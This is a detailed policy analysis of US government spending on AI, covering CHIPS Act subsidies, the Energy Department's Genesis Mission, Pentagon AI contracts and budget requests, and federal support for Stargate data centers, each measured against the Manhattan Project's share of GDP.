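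Commerce has some legal basis for taking stakes through research awards. Section 9906 tells the department to set up an investment fund for start-ups, and the funding rules NIST (2026) revised in April let it require shares, warrants or royalties as a condition of an award. But the law also says the private sector should help establish the fund, and GAO found that Commerce had started without private-sector help. GAO also found that Commerce's public statements did not explain how the new awards fit the research programs Congress had ordered.

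All of these awards draw on money that Congress appropriated in 2022, so they are new decisions about whom to fund and do not increase the total appropriated.

### The cost of the tax credit

The tax credit will probably cost more than the grants. Congress set it at 25 percent of qualifying investment in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. A company must start construction before December 31, 2026 to qualify. The credit applies to chip plants and factories that make chipmaking equipment. Data centers have separate tax breaks.

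The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the increase at $8.6 billion through 2034 in one version of the 2025 law. That sum covers only the extra percentage points, so it needs scaling up to give the cost of the whole credit. The committee's table doesn't show the new rate, however, and an earlier Senate draft would have raised it only to 30 percent. Two estimates are therefore possible:

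- If the $8.6 billion paid for five extra points, the full 35 percent costs seven times as much, or $60 billion.
- If it paid for ten extra points, the full 35 percent costs three and a half times as much, or $30 billion.

Neither estimate includes plants and equipment that entered service before 2026 and qualified for the old rate. However, a higher rate encourages companies to build more, and the government pays the full 35 percent on that additional investment. If the committee allowed for this, scaling up its figure overstates the cost.

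Company plans suggest that $30 billion is too low an estimate of the credit's cost. At 35 percent, the credit exceeds the $31.7 billion in grants once qualifying investment passes about $91 billion. TSMC plans to invest more than $165 billion in the US, since its $6.6 billion grant covers less than 4 percent of the total. The same calculation gives at least $160 billion for Micron. If only a third of the two companies' combined plans qualified, the credit would cost $38 billion. Intel plans to invest more than $100 billion and Samsung $37 billion, which brings the total for the four companies to about $460 billion. A 35 percent credit on all of that would cost about $160 billion. The real cost should be much lower, because some spending won't qualify and companies may never build everything they have announced. A reasonable working figure is $60 billion, with $30 billion as the low case.

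### How much of this serves AI?

Congress passed the CHIPS Act mainly for reasons other than AI. The US share of global chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, and the pandemic had disrupted imports. Legislators worried about the supply of chips for cars and weapons, as well as competition with China. The law directs the Commerce Department to close supply gaps across many types of chip, including older ones. Someone who classifies spending by purpose could reasonably call the subsidies insurance against losing access to East Asian factories and leave them out of an AI total.

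The argument for including the subsidies is that AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, need the same advanced plants, whatever Congress intended. In late 2025 TSMC reportedly moved the start of mass production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to 2027, and an executive cited AI demand as the reason. A government that wanted to direct AI development would need such plants, and would benefit from having them at home if war cut off supplies from Taiwan.

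Public money can also affect how soon the plants open. TSMC had delayed that Arizona plant by at least a year, partly because it was unsure about its award. In June 2021, more than a year before the act passed, chip companies began hiring in expectation of subsidies, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service. But the grant covers less than 4 percent of TSMC's costs, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the company builds in Arizona, especially when AI companies are eager to buy its chips.

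For comparison with the scenarios, how the chips are used matters more than why the government subsidized them, so the middle count stays at 59 percent for advanced logic, with a ceiling of 79 percent if memory is included. Advanced packaging is important for AI because accelerators depend on fast connections between processors and memory, but including it would raise the ceiling only to 82 percent. The main packaging awards, to Amkor, Absolics and SK hynix, total about $0.9 billion in grants.

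The larger uncertainty is Intel, which received more grant money than any other recipient. In the second quarter of 2026, data center and AI products brought in 41 percent of its product revenue, and most of the rest came from processors for PCs and other devices. Outside customers provided about 5 percent of its manufacturing division's revenue. So far, Intel's plants mainly make its own processors, but they could become important for AI, and Tesla is reportedly discussing having its AI chips made there. Counting only 41 percent of Intel's award as AI spending would lower the AI share of all grants from 59 to roughly 44 percent.

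The table uses the more generous figure of 59 percent. It values loans at 8 percent of their face value and counts the grants that paid for the government's Intel shares, but not the shares themselves. The AI column excludes the grants made since 2025 for minerals, magnets and power chips.

| Item | Full cost | AI part |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for plants, including Intel's | $31.7 billion | $18.1 billion |
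| Intel's Secure Enclave award | $3.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Final research awards with equity | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Loans, at subsidy cost | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Tax credit, working estimate | $60.0 billion | $35.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$96.3 billion** | **$56.2 billion** |

With the low estimate for the tax credit, the AI part falls to about $39 billion. Spreading the credit over 2026 to 2034 and everything else over 2024 to 2033 gives an average of about $6 billion a year while both are running, or 0.02 percent of US GDP. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP was twenty times as large. According to the Joint Committee's figures, the credit would cost the most in 2028, when the AI part of the whole package would reach about $11 billion. As a share of GDP, that is less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak.

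## The Genesis Mission and calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked for a program to produce AGI. Two years later Congress has not created one, and none of the chip subsidies was meant for that purpose. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest US program.

### The Commission's proposal

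The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 annual report was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for reaching AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for allocating industrial output. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

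The Commission did not specify an amount. The contracts could have cost a few billion dollars or hundreds of billions, depending on what Congress chose to buy. The rating would have cost the Treasury almost nothing, because it determines who gets scarce chips first without changing their price.

The best-known supporter was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who at the time also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company. Helberg argued that China was racing toward AGI and that countries quick to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission had offered very little evidence of such a race. This lack of evidence is a serious weakness because the case for moving quickly depends on China racing too.

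Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, so they expect China to try to stop an American project before it succeeds. China could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme, bomb the data centers. A project of this size would be hard to hide, since satellites can see large data centers and their power supply. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

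Their argument requires China to notice a dangerous project in time and to be able to disable it, which is far from certain if the decisive advances are in software. The argument also applies to private companies, since a lab close to superintelligence would look just as threatening to Beijing if shareholders had paid for it. It isn't an argument against public spending in general, since the three also want the United States to make more of its own AI chips.

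Congress did little with the recommendation. Its defense policy law for 2026 told the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Congress had also put some money into AI for science in a July 2025 budget law. The Energy Department got $150 million to take steps toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning up scientific data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, got $115 million.

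### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, runs it. Gil told the House Science Committee that the measures of success would be computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. None of these measures research output, so good results on all of them would not show whether productivity had doubled.

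The order required the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which connects researchers with federal data, computers and AI tools. Staff first have to clean up data that the national laboratories and other agencies have collected over decades. Researchers then train scientific models on the data and build AI agents that use the models to test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. Gil has said that in some of the department's workflows, supercomputers already conduct experiments and adjust them based on the results.

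The Energy Department published 26 scientific challenges in February 2026, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) added challenges that involve other agencies. For example, NASA and the Energy Department will apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of space data, and the health department will use the Energy Department's supercomputers to study hundreds of subtypes of rare cancers. NNSA and the Pentagon want to reduce the time it takes to design, test and certify weapon components.

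The Genesis Mission is far from a program to build AGI. Its own models are for fields such as materials science and biology, and companies provide access to general-purpose models. The mission is also fairly open, with about 70 organizations in its consortium and awards to universities across the country. A secret race for AGI would need to exclude most of these participants.

The computing is also too small. The department plans three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Nvidia said in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, both at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, these two machines together equal about 275,000 H100s. Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project would have 17 million, more than sixty times as many.

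Some official language makes the Genesis Mission sound more like a general AI project. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the program's purpose as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". One of the first awards went to a consortium that aims to build self-improving models. Gil has also warned that an adversary who adopted these methods first would be a thousand times better at science. But the awards are conventional research grants, and a few hundred of them don't amount to a plan for general AI.

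### Following the money

The executive order committed no money. Within three weeks the department announced $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. The awards included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which hosts models and data, and $30 million for the consortium on self-improving models. In March 2026 the department invited teams to compete for $293 million, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). More than 5,000 proposals came in. Gil told Axios that this was about two and a half times the department's previous record, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July the department chose 278 projects, roughly one in eighteen of those proposed.

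On the same day, the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Another $159 million for larger "Phase II" projects followed in October, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access, tokens (the units in which AI companies sell model use) and other help.

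| Date | Sum | Purpose | Origin of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Models, data and the American Science Cloud | July 2025 budget law and existing programs |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Competition for research teams | Probably 2026 appropriations |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Awards, datasets and facilities from over 15 agencies | Agencies' own budgets |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Twelve Phase II projects | Probably the March competition |
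| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and tokens | Companies, in kind |

These sums overlap, so adding $159 million to $293 million would count the same money twice. The October awards average about $13 million each, which fits the larger of the March competition's two tiers.

The narrow count therefore includes about $613 million from the first two rows, assuming the department signs an agreement with every team it has chosen. If the October money is separate, the figure is $772 million. Even if the department paid out the $613 million in a single year, it would be 0.002 percent of US GDP, about a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

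The broad count adds the agencies' $5 billion, the companies' $2.5 billion and a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan that Axios reported in June, for a total of $8.5 billion. This total is generous. The White House gave no period for the agencies' $5 billion, and part of their contribution is datasets and laboratories that the government already has. The tokens a company gives away can also cost it much less than their list price. Even if the $8.5 billion were all spent in one year, it would be only a fourteenth of the Manhattan Project's share.

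### How much of it is new?

Very little of this money adds to what the government already planned to spend. The clearest example is the $265 million in the July 2025 budget law, which Congress passed four months before the mission existed. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited that law with helping to start Genesis by paying for some of the December awards. Zhang notes that the department had opened competitions for some of the other December awards in 2024, under President Biden. The department would presumably have made many of those awards under another name.

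In early 2026, Gil said the department was using its ordinary appropriations for that year to launch many of the projects that followed, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). The $5 billion would also come from existing agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* treats the pledge as a change in the purpose of federal science money.

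### Congress holds back

The administration requested $1.2 billion for 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Most of the money was for the three supercomputers. It would have paid for running them, upgrading the laboratories that house them, and some work on quantum computing, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*.

The House bill provides no money for the office, but the House Appropriations Committee says the bill increases support for AI, including Genesis, within the Office of Science, the department's main research arm. The committee also wanted more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs, as the geophysicists' society AGU (2026) reported in June. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, had said in April that it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need".

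The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. The bill would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work, less than two fifths of the request. Congress had not passed a final bill when Wilkinson reported on the negotiations on November 23, and lawmakers were due back less than two weeks before the stopgap's December 11 deadline. Another stopgap would probably keep the mission's funding near its 2026 level.

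Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" and wants Congress to write it into law and fund it. For now it depends on an executive order that any later president can revoke and on money that Congress must approve each year. This uncertainty makes it hard for a laboratory to hire staff or order a supercomputer for 2030.

### Are other sciences paying for it?

When the Department of Energy created its AI and quantum office in late 2025, the science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that it would be carved out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. In the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the administration then proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.14 billion. Computing research would lose 1 percent of its budget, while biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent, and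 much of what remained of the latter would focus on AI and Genesis.

Sources disagree about where the $1.2 billion for the AI office would have come from. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes it as money reallocated from the Office of Science. Zhang traces it to unspent funds for hydrogen projects, which is likelier because it agrees with the Congressional Research Service and explains why the department left the sum out of its headline budget. The effect on science would have been much the same either way. By the committee's figures, the offices under Gil would have received $8.38 billion in total, compared with $8.26 billion the year before, so the new AI and quantum money would have almost exactly replaced what the Office of Science lost.

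Congress has resisted the proposed cuts to the Office of Science. It rejected a similar cut for 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would give the office about $8.5 billion, slightly more than it has now. Genesis has not shrunk the office's overall budget so far.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil in November rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He may be right that the department has broken no instruction from Congress. But he has also said that 2026 appropriations paid for much of the launch, and the mission had no defined budget of its own. Unless the department would have funded the same teams anyway, the money for Genesis projects would otherwise have gone to other projects. Comparing what each research program planned to award in 2026 with what it did award would show how large the shift has been.

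Gil also defends the proposed cuts, telling Semafor in *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026) that AI is making research more efficient and that private capital is covering more of the gap. Private funding is a plausible substitute for fusion, where investors hope to sell electricity one day, but much less so for atmospheric measurements, which the request would also cut and which few investors have reason to fund. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, told Tech Policy Press in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio and not a substitute for the rest.

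The trade-off is plainer outside the Energy Department. On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF was holding up, he said he didn't know the details. If the total shrinks while agencies find $5 billion for AI, research that doesn't use AI will have to shrink faster than the total.

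## Federal AI purchases, mainly by the Defense Department

The federal government spends much more on AI through ordinary contracts, most of them military, than it awards through the Genesis Mission. The best public measure of this spending is the $7.2 billion that Denford and colleagues found in their Brookings Institution study of federal contracts.

### What the $7.2 billion includes

Denford and colleagues have searched the descriptions of new contracts from three periods, using a database compiled by the data company Leadership Connect.

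| Contract dates | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

Over the latest period, which lasted about 31 months, the government obligated an average of $2.8 billion a year, or 0.009 percent of US GDP. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP was more than forty times as large. Total obligations rose more than tenfold between the last two periods, but the later period was longer, so the annual rate rose about sevenfold.

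The potential value is much higher than the obligated value because many of these contracts set only terms and a ceiling, the most an agency may order. The agency obligates money one order at a time. If it signs a five-year agreement for up to $100 million of software and orders $8 million in the first year, the obligated value is $8 million and the potential value is $100 million. Contracts of this kind make up most of the $91.8 billion. So far the government has obligated about 8 cents of each potential dollar, compared with 74 cents in the first period. Some of that drop may only reflect how recent the contracts are.

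The Defense Department signed 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of their potential value. The health department comes next, with 134 contracts worth up to $138 million. The Defense Department's share of the $7.2 billion in obligations must also be high. All the other agencies' contracts have a combined potential value of about $1.1 billion, so even if those agencies had obligated all of it, the Defense Department would still account for about 85 percent of obligations.

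*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the largest vendors. These companies mostly build software for agencies, connect systems or give technical advice. None trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

A keyword search misses contracts that pay for AI without mentioning it, such as a cloud computing contract that covers the servers a model runs on. The missed spending could be large. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion in contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. If only 1 percent of that was for AI, that $530 million would exceed the combined potential value of all contracts in the first period.

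The search also counts the full value of contracts in which AI plays a small part. A $50 million logistics contract that mentions an AI scheduling tool would add $50 million to the total. Since ChatGPT's release, vendors and officials have had more reason to use the term "AI", so some of the growth is probably relabeling. Public data can't show whether the search overcounts or undercounts overall. Even if it found only a fifth of what agencies spend on AI, the true figure would be $14 billion a year, and its share of GDP would be about a ninth of the Manhattan Project's.

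### A request almost as large as the Manhattan Project

The Pentagon has since asked for far more. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect its forces, and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) If spent in a single year, the combined $112.5 billion would equal 0.37 percent of GDP, almost the Manhattan Project's share.

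Most of this money depends on a law that Congress hasn't passed. The administration requested $1.1 trillion for defense in regular annual appropriations and $350 billion in one-time money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. This approach is recent. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon had $848 billion in regular appropriations and less than $2 billion in one-time reconciliation money, and it operated all year under a stopgap funding law, which normally prevents new programs from starting. In fiscal 2026 its regular appropriations rose only to $858 billion, but the July 2025 budget law added about $152 billion.

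| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, regular request | Fiscal 2027, one-time request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | Not separately listed here | Up to $12.5 billion | At least $46.0 billion |
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion (requested) | $14.8 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defenses against drones | $3.1 billion (requested) | $6.2 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million (received) | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |

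The 2026 requests come from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The last row overlaps with the two above it because the $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is the same one-time money as the $39.2 billion and $14.4 billion combined. The group tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Without the one-time money, the 2027 request for autonomous systems is close to the Pentagon's request a year earlier.

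Much of the drone money has little to do with AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allocates $16.9 billion to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defending against them, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to personnel and training. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together.

Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, defended the use of one-time money, telling reporters that it gave the department more flexibility over when to obligate funds and suited fast-changing technologies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Senate appropriators disagree, arguing in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies need steady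 annual funding before they will invest in new production. They also point out that almost a year after the July 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money it provided. An unusually large one-time appropriation could therefore take years to turn into contracts.

Congress has shown little interest in approving the full $350 billion. House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune has called it an "open question" whether Republicans have the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Passage is unlikely after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

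Senate appropriators have moved some of the requested one-time money into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about one-eighteenth of the one-time request. The bill isn't law, and as of December 3 lawmakers were still negotiating over another stopgap and had not agreed on a full-year defense budget, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

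Budget lines for AI also leave out some purchases. Military commands buy most of their software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs (Lackey 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). The war with Iran drained those accounts in 2026. The White House's June request for $87.6 billion in emergency money included no dedicated funding for AI software. The article includes a disclosure that Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military and would benefit from such funding.

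### Contracts with frontier AI companies

A national project in the scenarios would pay to develop frontier models, which is different from buying drones or office software. The closest the Pentagon has come is four contracts that its Chief Digital and AI Office signed in 2025, one with OpenAI in June and the others with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, though the headline of Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) makes the sums sound guaranteed.

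The contracts run for two years (Bowden 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). If the Pentagon ordered the maximum, it would spend $400 million a year, which as a share of GDP is about 1/300 of spending on the Manhattan Project. OpenAI would receive $100 million a year, or 1 percent of its annualized revenue when it signed. The Pentagon may spend much less than the maximum on Anthropic's contract. In September 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

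The contracts are mainly for adapting commercial technology. The companies help the Pentagon build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for office work and military missions. The Pentagon also offers commercial models to its roughly 3 million staff through a portal called GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Revenue from this work could help the companies pay for their next models, but it is too small to speed up their development much.

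In one respect, the government has moved faster than in the AI 2027 scenario, where the Defense Department doesn't begin contracting with the leading AI company until late 2026. But contracting has cost the government little, both in the scenario and in reality. The office that signed the actual contracts has since become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

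The Pentagon's plan for an "AI Arsenal" is much closer to a national project. Most of the Pentagon's AI request, $46.0 billion, was for government-owned computing that the military and the intelligence agencies would share. The plan includes a "strategic training core", regional computing centers near military commands, and smaller computers in containers for use in the field. The budget documents don't specify how much would go to training or what models the Pentagon would train.

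Under Berg and Ho's cost assumptions, $46 billion would buy the equivalent of about 800,000 H100 chips. That is almost three times as many as the Energy Department's Solstice and Equinox supercomputers contain combined, but less than a twentieth of the 17 million in an Apollo-scale project. If the Pentagon spent it all in one year, that would be 0.15 percent of GDP, more than a third of the Manhattan Project's share. But the department described it as a multiyear investment, so the annual share would be lower. All of the money was in the one-time request, and Congress has not approved it.

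The AI Arsenal, the rest of the unfunded request, and the unused contract ceilings therefore belong only in the broad count. The narrow count includes the $7.2 billion in obligations. Adding the four frontier contracts separately could count them twice, since their descriptions may well mention AI, in which case the keyword search already found them.

### What classified budgets could hide

Some military AI spending is secret. The Pentagon's one-time request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", with the details classified. Its January 2026 AI strategy also has a classified annex, according to *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026). Public contract databases leave out classified contracts, so the $7.2 billion excludes them.

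A secret program could easily be larger than everything in the narrow count. The Senate's draft defense bill, which also funds the intelligence agencies, totals nearly $1.1 trillion. An AI program costing $10 billion a year would be less than 1 percent of that total but more than three times the annual obligations that Denford and colleagues found.

A program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be much harder to hide. The original was secret, but the United States was then spending more than a third of its GDP on the military. The Senate committee puts its 2027 defense budget at 3.22 percent of GDP, so a program costing 0.4 percent would take an eighth of it. The money would probably have to come from the $489 billion in the Senate's draft for buying and developing weapons. At $122 billion a year, the program would use a quarter of those funds, and Congress has already assigned large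 parts of them to ships, aircraft and munitions.

The supply of chips sets another limit. An Apollo-scale project would spend nearly as much on AI hardware each year as Berg and Ho expected all US buyers to spend. Purchases that large would show up in Nvidia's sales and in the prices other customers paid. A classified program costing a few billion dollars a year might not, especially if it rented computing power from companies that already had it.

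## Stargate and federal support for private data centers

On January 21, 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a company that would invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centers over four years. Spread evenly, the full amount is $125 billion a year, or 0.41 percent of US GDP, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's peak share. The planned spending would amount to a mobilization if Stargate counted as a state project.

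OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* names four founding investors: OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The federal government was not among them. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately, but SoftBank still had to borrow part of that sum from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

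### What became of the $500 billion

A year after its announcement, the joint venture had no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI turned instead to long leases with Oracle and other companies. By April 2026 it was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. This makes the $500 billion hard to audit, since OpenAI can count almost any computing it rents toward the total.

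Construction went ahead anyway. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites under development in April, one of them partly running, and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts. It had signed contracts for that capacity, but most of it doesn't exist yet.

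The table draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Thomas's (2026) Cleanview newsletter report on the Shackelford County gas plant, and OpenAI's (2026) August announcement of the Ohio lease.

| Site | Owner or developer | Latest status | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, leasing from Crusoe | 0.6 gigawatts running in April 2026 | Larger than the part now running |
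| Milam, Texas | SoftBank | Under construction, nothing online in July 2026 | 0.86 gigawatts, 2.5 million H100-equivalents |
| New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips | Under construction in September 2026 | 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Construction well underway in October 2026 | 2.6 gigawatts of permitted gas power |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | First 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 | About 8 gigawatts |

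Epoch AI estimates that Milam will cost $32.5 billion, or about $38 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, the capacity running in Abilene in April was worth about $23 billion. The partners and their landlords had spent more than this because they were also paying for unfinished sites, but fifteen months after the announcement, the running capacity was worth less than 5 percent of the announced investment.

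The planned Milam and New Mexico sites alone would hold 7.6 million H100-equivalents, about 28 percent of the 27 million that Berg and Ho estimated for a national project that took over most American AI hardware.

Private capital markets are paying for these data centers. Oracle said in November 2026 that share sales, bonds and credit from its suppliers had fully funded its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*. In Ohio, OpenAI will start paying rent on each block of capacity only when that block is ready, so SB Energy has to finance construction first.

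### What Washington supplied

Most federal help has required little federal spending. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and open federal land to them. SB Energy has since asked the federal Permitting Council to manage its application to the Army Corps of Engineers for the Ohio site. Managing the application takes some government staff time, but it could be worth far more to a developer, since a month's delay leaves billions of dollars of equipment idle.

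The Ohio campus covers private land and parcels of a former uranium enrichment plant that the Energy Department controls. JBIC, a Japanese state bank helping to finance the site's power plants, puts their combined area at about 2,000 acres. Even if it were all federal land worth $10,000 an acre, giving it away would cost the government only $20 million.

The value of tariff relief is harder to estimate. In April 2025 the administration exempted servers and chips from its new "reciprocal" tariffs. At the 10 percent base rate, a company importing $10 billion of servers saved $1 billion. The government's revenue loss is smaller than that, because it had not been collecting this tariff before and companies would have imported less if they had to pay it.

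| Support | Recipient's gain | Public cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Earlier opening | Staff time |
| Federal land in Ohio | A large site with grid connections | At most about $20 million, on the assumptions above |
| Loan to reopen a Three Mile Island reactor | Cheaper credit on $1 billion | About $80 million, at the 8 percent rate for chip loans |
| Tariff exemption | Up to $1 billion per $10 billion of servers | Less than the gain |
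| Diplomatic backing | Foreign investment and overseas sites | No separate budget cost |

The Energy Department's loan for the Three Mile Island reactor goes to the power company Constellation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links the revival of such reactors to demand from data centers, and Microsoft has agreed to buy Three Mile Island's electricity.

Diplomatic backing has had mixed results. Trump's trade negotiators secured Japanese money for the Ohio power plants, and the administration supported Stargate's expansion to the United Arab Emirates. But in April 2026 OpenAI put its British site on hold despite a deal with the British government. OpenAI cited energy prices and regulation, while a British minister replied that only the company's access to finance had changed.

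### Tax deferred and tax forgone

The 2025 tax law changed when companies can deduct the cost of equipment. A company ordinarily deducts the cost of servers from its taxable profit in six annual installments. Under the 2025 law it can deduct the whole cost in the first year. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent federal tax rate:

| Year | Tax saved, ordinary schedule | Tax saved, full first-year deduction | Change in the Treasury's receipts |
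|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 million | $2,100 million | −$1,680 million |
| 2 | $672 million | 0 | +$672 million |
| 3 | $403 million | 0 | +$403 million |
| 4 | $242 million | 0 | +$242 million |
| 5 | $242 million | 0 | +$242 million |
| 6 | $121 million | 0 | +$121 million |

The company saves $2.1 billion in tax either way. The Treasury collects $1.68 billion less in the first year and recovers all of it over the next five, losing only the use of the money in the meantime. At 4 percent interest, the tax savings from ordinary deductions have a present value of $1.96 billion, so the tax forgone is about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the price. Counting the whole first-year loss as a subsidy would overstate it twelvefold. The old rules would still have allowed an immediate 20 percent deduction in 2026, so the change itself costs $112 million.

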